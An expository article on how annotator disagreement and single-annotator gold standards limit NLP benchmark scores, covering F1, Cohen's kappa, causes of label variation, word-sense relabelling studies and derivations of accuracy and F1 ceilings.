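# How annotator disagreement and single-annotator gold standards limit NLP benchmark scores

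## How human labels become a benchmark score

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that develops software for human language, such as programs that translate text, sort it or extract facts from it. To measure how well such a program works, researchers run it on texts that people have already labelled and count how often its output matches their labels. The texts, the labels and the counting rule make up a benchmark, and the labels are its gold standard. Scores usually run from 0 to 100. People often label the same text differently, so a system can lose points for a reasonable answer that differs from the gold standard. The highest score a system can expect against a gold standard, called the score ceiling, can therefore be below 100, although most readers assume that a system without faults would score 100.

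### One sentence, from raw text to gold standard

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a competition in which sixteen systems looked for the names of persons, organisations and locations, as well as miscellaneous names, in newspaper and newswire text. In the paper's sample sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a system should label "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location.

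Now take a sentence with a small difficulty in it: "Dr. Ruth Halloran joined Siemens in Munich." Does the person's name include "Dr."?

An annotation scheme is the set of categories and written instructions that annotators follow when they label texts. The scheme should settle whether a title such as "Mr." is part of a person's name, but published schemes differ. MUC-6 was one of the Message Understanding Conferences, where developers tested their systems on shared data. Under its *Guidelines That Pertain Only to PERSON*, annotators mark "Harry Schearer" and leave out "Mr.", but they include "Jr." as part of a name. The CoNLL-2003 organisers mostly followed the MUC conventions.

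Amalvy and Labatut (2024), in *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties*, do the opposite and include the title in the label. They label novels to map the relations between characters, and a title can change which character a name refers to. In Balzac's *Eugénie Grandet*, "Madame Guillaume Grandet" is a woman, and without "Madame" the label would point to her husband. *The definition of named entities* attributes a third convention to the Linguistic Data Consortium, a producer of language datasets. Under that convention the title gets its own label, so "Vice President John Smith" has two labels.

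These conventions are all valid and suit different uses, but a system that has learned one will lose points on every titled name in a gold standard that follows another.

Annotation schemes also change once people start to use them. Amalvy and Labatut at first had no label for language names, but their annotators marked them anyway, probably because the same word often names both a language and its speakers. The two researchers then added languages to their miscellaneous category.

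Suppose the scheme for the Halloran sentence has no rule on titles. Annotator A marks "Dr. Ruth Halloran" as a person and annotator B marks "Ruth Halloran". Both mark Siemens as an organisation and Munich as a location. Someone then compares the two versions and picks one, a step called adjudication. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, describe the adjudicator as the final judge of the data that developers generally go on to use for training. If only one person labelled the text, there is no adjudication, and that person's labels become the gold standard. In both cases developers typically receive one answer per name, with no sign of disagreement.

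### Precision, recall and F1

Say the adjudicator chose B's version, and a system then produces exactly what A wrote. To score it, the CoNLL-2003 organisers used exact match: a name in the system's output counts as correct only if its start, its end and its type all equal those in the gold standard. That gives three counts. True positives (TP) are names in the output that match the gold standard. False positives (FP) are names in the output that match nothing, and false negatives (FN) are gold-standard names that the system failed to produce. Then

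$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

so precision is the share of the output that is right, and recall is the share of the gold labels that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Siemens and Munich are true positives. "Dr. Ruth Halloran" does not exactly match any gold label, so it is a false positive. The gold label "Ruth Halloran" is a false negative because nothing in the output exactly matches it. The disagreement over whether to include "Dr." therefore counts as two errors. The table compares this result with two other possible outputs.

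| System's label for the person | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ruth Halloran" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Dr. Ruth Halloran" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| no label at all | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

The system would have had a higher F1 score if it had missed Halloran's name completely than if it had found the name but included her title. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, objected to F1 because it rewards a system for leaving out an entity whenever it is moderately unsure of the boundary or type. Of the 887 errors his own system made on the CoNLL-2003 English development data, 649 were real names that the system found but gave the wrong type, boundary or both. Most of these (472) were errors of type alone, though he notes that boundary errors are much more common in biological text.

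The size of the effect depends on how often the disputed case comes up. In a test set of 100 names, ten of them with titles, a system that follows the other title convention but otherwise matches the gold labels gets 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 90.0.

A different counting rule reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, counts each near miss once, as half a false positive and half a false negative. On a German test set with 6,178 names, this rule raised one system's F1 from 85.05 to 88.80 with no change in its output. The Halloran sentence's score would rise from 66.7 to 80.0, but it would still lose 20 points over a title that careful annotators could reasonably have included.

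Another option is to write the known disagreement into the scorer. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) covers systems that find personal information in text, and its scorer treats honorifics as neutral, so "Dr. Maya Chen" and "Maya Chen" receive the same score. "President" before a name does not count as an honorific under these rules, and other boundary errors still lower the score. This approach works for honorifics because it is well known that conventions differ there, but it can't help with disagreements that nobody has noticed.

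Some labelling inconsistencies occur within a single gold standard. Manning gives an example from GENIA, a collection of labelled biology abstracts. One gene label covers all of "human interleukin-2 gene", but another covers only "IL-2 gene" in the phrase "human IL-2 gene". A system that treats "human" consistently gets one of the two wrong.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Researchers have to calculate it from the labels as they stood before adjudication, and the annotators must have worked independently. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that if annotators discuss hard cases with each other or settle them by majority vote, the data no longer show whether other people would reproduce the labels. (Blind annotation, where annotators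 see neither each other's labels nor a machine's suggestions, is a way to protect this independence.)

There are many agreement measures. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing between them, sorts them by the kind of labelling: one category per item, marked stretches of text, or scores on a scale. For categories the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of items with matching labels divided by the number of items. Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information:

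| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 50 of the 100 utterances, so percentage agreement is 70%. Some of this agreement would occur even if both had labelled at random. How much depends on the number of categories and how uneven they are. Random labelling gives 50% agreement with two equally common categories and 33% with three. If there are two categories and 95% of utterances are statements, two people who label at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

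Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each category. In the table, A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That makes $P_e$ = 0.54 and κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35, so the annotators reached about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

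Kappa measures agreement between two annotators who label the same items. Fleiss's version allows more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing labels. Many researchers treat 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability, though Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They and James also stress that agreement shows consistency, not correctness, since two annotators can share the same misconception.

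### Why tasks with marked stretches use F1

Kappa needs a complete table of the annotators' decisions, including a count of the items that both rejected. That count is easy to get for dialogue utterances but not for names, because annotators choose for themselves which stretches of text to mark. GATE's *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks*, part of the manual for a text-processing toolkit, explains that a "non-entity" is not well defined and that nobody knows how many words it should have.

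The Halloran sentence has seven words, so it contains 28 possible stretches of one or more neighbouring words. A and B between them marked four of these, leaving 24 unmarked, which gives a kappa of 0.63. If only stretches of up to three words count as candidates, 14 remain unmarked and the same labels give a kappa of 0.60.

So researchers usually drop the empty cell and use F1 between the annotators. They treat one annotator's labels as the gold standard and score the other's against them. It doesn't matter who plays which part, because, as *RLIMS-P* (2014) points out in a comparison of two curators of biology abstracts, swapping the roles only swaps precision and recall. With $a$ for the stretches that both marked, $b$ for those that only the first annotator marked and $c$ for those that only the second marked,

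$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}.$$

A and B's agreement is 4/6, or 0.67, which is also the score a system copying A's labels would get against B's. Agreement and system performance are then on the same scale, which is why many researchers compare them.

Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed out in 2005 that kappa approaches F1 as the number of unmarked stretches, $d$, grows while $a$, $b$ and $c$ stay fixed. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows this with $a$ = 227, $b$ = 31 and $c$ = 50, for which F1 is 0.849. Kappa is only 0.675 when $d$ = 192, but it climbs towards 0.849 as $d$ rises to nearly 40,000. This follows from rewriting the kappa formula as $1-\kappa = (1-P_o)/(1-P_e)$. With $n$ stretches in all, the numerator is $(b+c)/n$ and, for large $n$, the denominator is close to $(2a+b+c)/n$. The $n$ cancels, leaving $(b+c)/(2a+b+c)$, which is $1-F_1$.

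Boguslav and Cohen describe chance agreement in this situation as effectively zero. That holds for the chance that two people marking at random pick the same stretch. But the $P_e$ in the formula moves towards 1, because random markers would agree on nearly all stretches by leaving them unmarked.

Researchers have built chance-corrected measures of agreement on marked spans of text, but these need extra assumptions about what random marking would look like. Artstein and Poesio describe one by Krippendorff, in which the disagreement between two overlapping spans grows with the square of the parts that don't overlap, so it stays small when annotators differ only on whether to include "Dr." In 2008 they knew of nobody in computational linguistics who had tried it. James describes a later measure, gamma, as conceptually complex and slow to compute, and gives exact-match F1 as the common practice.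 Exact-match F1 has no agreed scale for what counts as good, and a differing boundary lowers the score between two annotators as much as it lowers a system's score.

In the 2003 competition, the best system for English scored 88.76, 11.24 points short of 100. How much of a gap like that comes from the system, and how much comes from the labels and would remain however good the system was?

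## Why annotators disagree: mistakes, unclear categories and real differences of judgement

The share of that gap due to the labels depends on why annotators disagree, because dataset builders can remove only some causes of disagreement. It helps to sort the causes by what would remove them.

A mistake is a label that the annotator would withdraw after a second look. For example, a passage in SuperGLUE, a widely used set of ten language-understanding tasks, explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The accompanying question is whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad, and the gold answer is yes. An annotator who reread the passage would change that answer to no. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists this item among the errors and ambiguous items found in the gold labels.

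An unclear category is a fault in the annotation scheme, such as the missing rule on "Dr." Annotators A and B understood the Halloran sentence the same way and would have chosen the same label if the scheme had included that rule. A better scheme therefore removes this kind of disagreement.

Annotators have a real difference of judgement when they read carefully, have clear instructions and still interpret the text differently. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) discusses a sentence saying that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Asked whether this sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, readers who consider why the shortage mattered will say yes, while those who go only by the words on the page will say no. Rereading wouldn't change their answers, and a rule that made them all choose the same label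 wouldn't change how they interpret the sentence.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, which can arise when the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure or several answers are right. The term excludes slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" for these cases because it implies that only one view can hold.

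*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces disagreement to the annotator (opinions and background), the text (ambiguity) or the moment (mood and attention). This is a reasonable account of causes, but it is less help to someone deciding what to do about two conflicting labels. It also omits poorly designed annotation schemes, because Basile and colleagues assume a properly defined task.

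### Tests that separate the causes

A dataset builder can test a disputed item in four ways. The table gives the result to expect under each cause.

| Test | Mistake | Unclear category | Real difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same person labels the item again | The label usually changes | It can go either way | The label usually stays, unless the person sees both readings |
| Someone rewrites the instruction | Little changes | The disagreement disappears | The labels may converge, but the readings don't |
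| The annotators give reasons | One of them withdraws | They cite different rules, or none | Both reasons hold up |
| More people label the item | The odd label stays rare | The split persists | The split persists |

No single test separates all three causes. Adding annotators, for example, exposes mistakes but doesn't distinguish unclear categories from real differences of judgement.

### Asking the same person twice

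Intra-annotator agreement is how often one annotator gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. Very few NLP papers report it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the field's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that did, more than half of them about machine translation.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment on four tasks. In offence detection, annotators decide whether a text is offensive, and in sentiment analysis, whether it is positive, negative or objective. In entailment, they decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether an expression refers to something. For each task, the researchers picked 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about and had the same crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. Of the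 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart: agreement (%) | Self-contradiction (%) | Two different people: agreement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offence | 74.4 | 25.6 | 68.3 |
| Sentiment | 69.2 | 30.8 | 63.6 |
| Entailment | 72.6 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| Anaphora | 80.5 | 19.5 | 76.2 |
| Overall | 74.2 | 25.8 | 66.7 |

Annotators contradicted themselves on about one item in four. Self-agreement ranged from 67.5% for the least consistent person to 81.5% for the most consistent, so a few careless participants do not account for the result. An earlier study of hate speech, which used a similar interval between rounds and the same recruitment platform, found 74.5% self-agreement.

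Two different people disagreed on 33.3% of the items, and one person disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.8%, so bringing in a different person added only 7.5 percentage points. On these items, at least, most of the disagreement looks like individuals wavering between labels. If it came mostly from fixed differences in outlook, people would have repeated their own labels far more often.

An annotator who changes a label hasn't necessarily made a mistake, though. Someone who sees two good readings of a sentence may pick one in the first round and the other two weeks later. The figures also come from difficult items, which the researchers had chosen for disagreement, and from 16 crowdworkers who may not always have been paying attention. Annotators would surely be more consistent on ordinary items. Two earlier studies also found that people became less consistent as the gap between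 rounds grew.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual items by measuring both how much annotators agree with each other and how consistently each annotator labels the same item. If annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own labels, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was poor. On this basis, 14.5% of the items were subjective, 36.5% ambiguous and 40.0% straightforward. For the remaining 9.0%, annotators agreed with each other but were inconsistent individually, which the researchers associate with systematic errors.

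To check the diagnosis, Abercrombie and colleagues asked two researchers with doctorates and a background in NLP to sort the items into the same three types, subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Agreement between the two was low, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Their judgements were also not significantly related to how consistently the crowdworkers had labelled the items (p = 0.26). Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment failed to validate their framework. Even when the causes of disagreement are clearly defined, people can be unable to tell from the text alone which one applies.

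Annotators in the experiment also repeated their own labels more consistently on offence and anaphora than on sentiment and entailment. This contradicts the common assumption that people are less consistent on offence and sentiment, which are supposed to be matters of opinion, than on entailment and anaphora, which are supposed to be matters of fact about language. The result may partly be because the offence and anaphora tasks have two labels and the others have three, and random labelling matches more often with two.

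### Adding annotators and asking for reasons

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about entailment is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After discarding unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

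If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings $x$ should form a single bell curve whose mean $\mu$ is that answer. If people fall into camps, a mixture of several bell curves should describe the ratings better:

$$p_{\text{single}}(x) = \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu, \sigma^2), \qquad p_{\text{mixture}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of ratings in camp $k$. A mixture can overfit the data it has seen, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten ratings per pair, fitted both models to the rest and compared how well each predicted the held-out ratings. For most pairs the two did equally well, which suggests one answer plus noise. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. The second camp also appeared among people whose ratings the model had never seen, so it wasn't a fluke of the sample.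 Plank cites the study as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of the data.

This rules out random mistakes as the explanation for those pairs, but not an unclear scheme. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light and asked people to use their best judgement, so two camps may have formed because people understood the question in two different ways. When the entailment task was new, Zaenen and colleagues wanted a tighter definition that fixed how much world knowledge annotators could use, and Manning replied that the task should come naturally to people without training. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning. The disagreement persisted when they varied how much context people saw, but a stricter definition might still have merged some of the camps.

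It can take more than 10 annotators per item to show the camps they fall into. When Aroyo and Welty had crowdworkers label relations between medical terms, the distribution of labels settled at about 15 workers per sentence. With 10 workers, it still differed from the distribution with 20 or 30. They expect the number needed to vary with the subject.

Asking annotators for their reasons is cheaper than hiring fifteen of them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, because datasets don't normally keep this information. When two annotators disagree, the record helps to explain why. If they cited different guidelines, that suggests the guidelines contradict each other, and if neither could cite one, that suggests a gap. If both cited the same guideline, either one of them made a mistake or the guideline leaves room for judgement,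 and somebody has to ask them to find out which.

### Keeping the disagreement or prescribing an answer

Rewriting the instructions has the largest effect of the four tests and is the hardest to interpret. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 20 and varied only the instructions.

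| Instruction | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.90 | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition only) | 72.50 | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.72 | 0.78 |

Annotators given a short definition of hateful content disagreed as much as annotators asked for their own opinion, and about much the same posts. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues think people hold different beliefs about what is hateful, and that annotators following the guidelines applied a specified belief instead of their own. They therefore don't see the original disagreement as a fault in the annotation scheme.

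"Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" distinguishes two ways to build a dataset. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. Prescriptive annotation asks everyone to apply one view, set out in the guidelines. The case for prescriptive annotation is mostly practical. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its content policy, whatever its annotators think of the policy. Disagreement then becomes useful for quality control, because it means that either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Written rules also let outsiders see which view the dataset encodes and object to it.

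Röttger and colleagues admit that prescribing how annotators should label has drawbacks. Guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. Someone also has to decide whose view becomes the rule, and minority views can easily be left out.

Aroyo and Welty argue that ever more detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators end up making choices they don't believe in. Their example comes from the 2002 guidelines for ACE, a programme for extracting information from text. In the example sentence, Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. The most natural reading is that she has left the capital, but the guidelines treat geographic relations as static and so count the sentence as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow this rule will agree on a label that many readers would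 call wrong.

Disagreement, on this view, carries information that a single label discards. Aroyo and Welty's annotators all mark a treatment relation when a sentence says that antibiotics are the standard treatment for typhus, but they disagree when it only mentions a wartime shortage of antibiotics. Their disagreement identifies the vaguer sentence, which a developer might reasonably want to give less weight in training or scoring. Hiring experts doesn't eliminate disagreement. In one of Aroyo and Welty's experiments, medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. They were also far more likely than crowdworkers to mark a relation that the sentence didn't express, because they knew it to be true.

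Some disagreement comes from the annotation scheme rather than the readers. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences describes patients with kidney failure who develop a disease after receiving a contrast agent, and annotators split over whether the agent "causes" the disease or has it as a "side effect". Neither experts nor laypeople could tell from a sentence which relation it expressed. Merging the two relations would end this disagreement and lose very little information.

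The hate speech experiment doesn't answer Aroyo and Welty, because it measured only agreement, and they accept that guidelines increase agreement. The two sides have different uses for the labels in mind. If the labels exist to apply an existing policy, quality means following that policy, and Röttger and colleagues are right. If the aim is to find out what people understand by a text, as it is for Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, a rule that overrides that understanding spoils the data. Röttger and colleagues accept both aims. They object to datasets built without choosing between them, where vague instructions let personal views in and a majority vote then hides those views, so the dataset records neither a range of views nor a consistent rule.

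Benchmarks often fall into this middle ground. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on data annotation from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that the search for a single "ground truth" still treats human disagreement as technical noise. Plank asks dataset builders to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data. This would preserve the evidence of disagreement, but Plank concedes that researchers have largely overlooked how to tell errors from real variation. Röttger and colleagues note the same weakness in descriptive data. Measuring a population's views properly also takes a lot of labelling. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people and could cover only 15 texts.

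### Word senses: one task with all three causes

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. The senses usually come from WordNet, a database of English that divides meanings very finely. For a sample of 100 words with several meanings, WordNet lists an average of 4.44 senses per word, compared with 3.24 in professional dictionaries. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three professional dictionary writers to independently relabel 363 items from a standard test set, without telling them the existing labels.

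The existing label for the word "week" in one news report was a plain mistake. The report says that verbal fireworks have dominated some talks for the past week. The label was "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday", but all three lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days". Nothing in the text mentions Sunday, so a second look was enough to catch the mistake.

The word "however" is harder to classify. It opens a sentence reporting that, in two studies, patients with certain cancers survived longer. The existing label was WordNet's concession sense, "despite anything to the contrary", and all three lexicographers preferred the contrast sense, "by contrast; on the other hand". Their agreement suggests another mistake, but Philippov and colleagues blame WordNet for separating the two senses at all. They are probably right, because few readers would notice that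 there was a choice to make. One lexicographer explained that the choice depended on a note in parentheses in WordNet's definition, that the concession sense usually follows a concession.

The lexicographers reached no consensus on 29 items. One of these refers to "fundamental insights" into the workings of cancer. One lexicographer chose the sense "being or involving basic facts or principles", another chose "far-reaching and thoroughgoing in effect", and the third selected both, commenting that both fit perfectly and the context doesn't clarify which is meant. Rereading can't settle the disagreement because the sentence doesn't indicate the intended sense.

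For each of a further 27 items, at least two of the lexicographers found no usable answer. For some, WordNet lacked the sense. It offers only the medical condition for "mute", but the text was about politicians who might choose to keep quiet. For others, the sentence itself was defective, such as a clumsy translation from French about looking for "missing points of growth". Neither a second look nor a better annotation scheme removes disagreement caused by bad source text, and the only remedy is to repair the sentence or drop it.

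The three lexicographers agreed unanimously on 35.5% of all 363 items, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.537. That is low for professionals with a written brief and the same list of senses, but the items were not typical. Philippov and colleagues sent an item for review only if at least six of eight versions of an AI model, GPT-5.5, disputed its existing label, which selected 363 of the 4,917 items in the test set. The kappa therefore doesn't estimate how well lexicographers would agree on the rest.

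### What happens when senses merge

If the categories are too fine, merging them should remove disagreement. Philippov and colleagues grouped WordNet's senses into broader concepts and rescored the lexicographers' existing choices. The number of items with unanimous agreement rose from 129 to 229 of the 363 items (63.1%), and kappa rose to 0.740. The other 134 items stayed split, so over-fine senses explain a good part of the disagreement but not all.

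The models' accuracy rose as well. On the 307 reviewed items that kept a label, GPT-5.5 went from 66.1% to 87.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 64.8% to 86.6% and Claude Fable 5 from 68.1% to 87.3%. (On the full test set, with its many easy items, all three score about 95% even with the fine senses.)

Part of this improvement is automatic. Two labels that match before a merger still match after it, and some that differed will now match too, so neither agreement nor accuracy can fall. To test the choice of groups, Philippov and colleagues made 1,000 random groupings with the same number and sizes of groups. Random merging raised accuracy by 9.2 to 9.8 points on average, and the real grouping raised it by 19.2 to 21.8. Kappa rose by 0.093 on average with random merging and by 0.203 with the real grouping. Nearly half of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer options, and the rest from merging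 the senses that people and models confuse.

Kappa's chance correction also needs care. Philippov and colleagues calculated it over all the senses of all the words together, which makes chance agreement almost zero. But an annotator choosing at random among one word's senses is much more likely to match, and merging senses raises the odds further by cutting the average number of options from 7.7 to 4.2. When the researchers corrected for chance item by item, merging raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.60, a smaller gain from a lower start than with the pooled calculation.

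The researchers disclose a conflict of interest. The broader concepts come from Glite, the company behind the study, which uses them in a product for language learners. They therefore repeated the analysis with three public groupings: CSI, WordNet's own broad "supersenses" and WordNet Domains, which sorts senses by subject.

| Grouping | Average accuracy of the three models (%) | Fleiss's kappa among lexicographers |
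| --- | --- | --- |
| WordNet, no merging | 66.3 | 0.537 |
| Glite (the company's own) | 87.0 | 0.740 |
| CSI | 78.3 | 0.645 |
| WordNet supersenses | 80.7 | 0.683 |
| WordNet Domains | 81.2 | 0.575 |

Accuracy and agreement rise under every grouping, and most under Glite's. Philippov and colleagues point out that Glite's grouping also comes closest to how five professional dictionaries divide the same words, which may explain its larger gains. The public groupings are still the safer guide to the size of the effect. Agreement barely improves under WordNet Domains, but its categories span many different words, so the chance correction subtracts more.

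Other results fit the idea that WordNet's senses are too fine. The lexicographers agreed unanimously on 52.5% of the items with two possible senses but on only 27% of those with eight or more. With senses merged into the Glite groups, unanimous agreement was between 59% and 74% however many senses a word had. Verbs, which WordNet divides especially finely, gained the most, from 29.7% to 67.0%.

Merging two categories removes a disagreement by dropping the distinction between them, and it isn't always clear whether that counts as a repair. One sentence in a report on a court ruling says there was no evidence that passion had driven the jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", a basis for belief, and one of them explained that nobody had presented this evidence at a trial. The third chose the legal sense because the context is a court ruling. Both reasons hold up, so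 by that test this is a real difference of judgement. But all three agree once the senses are merged, which makes it a case of overly fine categories. A new rule could also end the disagreement, either by reserving the legal sense for material presented at trial or by extending it to everything in a court report.

The tests conflict because the answer depends on who needs the distinction. A tool for searching court records may need it even though a language learner doesn't. A benchmark that uses WordNet's fine senses has to choose, and a two-to-one vote makes the everyday sense the gold label. The benchmark then marks a system wrong for giving the third lexicographer's answer, even though the lexicographer had a good reason for it.

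## The highest score a system can expect against human labels

Because the lexicographers disagreed over "evidence," a system can lose a point whichever answer it gives. Suppose the benchmark's makers had asked only one of the three, picked at random. The gold label would then be the everyday sense two times in three and the legal sense one time in three. The sentence doesn't show who labeled it, so a system's best choice is the everyday sense, which would be right two times in three.

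### The ceiling for accuracy

The same reasoning works for a whole benchmark. Let $p_i(y)$ be the share of competent annotators who would choose label $y$ for item $i$. Together these shares form the item's label distribution. If the gold label is the decision of one randomly chosen annotator, the answer $y$ is right with probability $p_i(y)$, so the best answer is the most common label. Over $N$ items, the highest accuracy a system can expect is

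$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_y\, p_i(y)$$

The score ceiling, $C$, is the top label's share, averaged over items. Much of the research is about $1-C$, called the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any predictor can expect from the same input.

Take a collection in which annotators are unanimous on 70% of the items, split 80/20 on another 20% and split 50/50 on the last 10%. Its ceiling is

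$$C = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.91$$

A system that always gives each item's most common label still loses nine points out of 100. The 50/50 items make up a tenth of the collection but account for five of those points.

A system scores lower on average if it varies its answers to reflect the range of opinion among annotators. On an item that splits annotators 80/20, a system that gave the minority answer 20% of the time would match a single annotator's label with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.8 for always giving the majority answer.

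Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, starts from the same formula and points out that the shares depend on the annotators, guidelines, context and labels used. Changing any of these changes the ceiling. For instance, merging WordNet's senses raises it for the same sentences. The ceiling also depends on how the gold label is chosen, so using a majority vote gives a different ceiling from using a single random annotator's label.

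### The ceiling for F1

F1 needs its own derivation, because the value of marking one stretch of text depends on what else the system marks. Let $p_i$ now be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator marks stretch $i$, and let $S$ be the set of stretches that the system marks. On average, the output contains $T=\sum_{i \in S} p_i$ true positives, and the gold standard contains $G=\sum_i p_i$ marks in all. The denominator of F1, $2TP+FP+FN$, is the number of stretches in the output plus the number in the gold standard. For a large test set, therefore,

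$$F_1 \approx \frac{2T}{|S|+G}$$

If the system marks one more stretch, which has probability $p$ of being correct, the numerator of $F_1$ grows by $2p$ on average and the denominator by 1. This raises $F_1$ only if the ratio of the two additions, $2p/1$, is larger than $F_1$ itself, which means $p > F_1/2$. The best system therefore marks every stretch whose probability exceeds half the best attainable $F_1$, and no others.

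Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches it by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that if the probabilities are known, no more complicated rule does better than a simple cut-off of this kind.

Suppose a text has 100 stretches that every annotator marks and 60 that each annotator marks half the time. One annotator's gold standard will then contain 130 marks on average.

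| What the system marks | Marks in output | Expected true positives | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 100 sure stretches | 100 | 100 | 200/230 ≈ 0.870 |
| All 160 stretches | 160 | 130 | 260/290 ≈ 0.897 |

The doubtful stretches have a probability of 0.5, which is above 0.448 (half of 0.897), so marking them is right and the ceiling is about 0.897. (The average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages, here by only about 0.0002.) The ideal system has perfect recall in this example, but about 19% of its output counts as wrong.

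If only 40% of annotators marked each of the 60 doubtful stretches, the best choice would change from marking everything, which would give 0.873, to marking only the sure stretches, which would give 0.893.

The cut-off is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5, and an ideal system may have to mark stretches that most annotators would leave alone. The cut-off also depends on the rest of the collection. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with probability 0.1. A system should mark it if it has the highest probability in its collection, but should leave it unmarked in a large collection where everything else has a probability of 0.5, because the best F1 there is about 2/3 and the cut-off about 1/3.

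When annotators disagree about boundaries, even an ideal system may skip a name that they all recognise. Suppose 40% of annotators include a person's title, 35% leave it out and 25% mark only the surname. Under exact match, the most popular version has a probability of only 0.4. If the best F1 for the collection is around 0.9, the cut-off for marking an entity is about 0.45, so the ideal system skips the name. Manning's complaint that F1 rewards leaving out doubtful entities therefore applies even to a perfect system. If annotators instead split 50/50 over including "Dr.", marking either version never lowers the expected F1.

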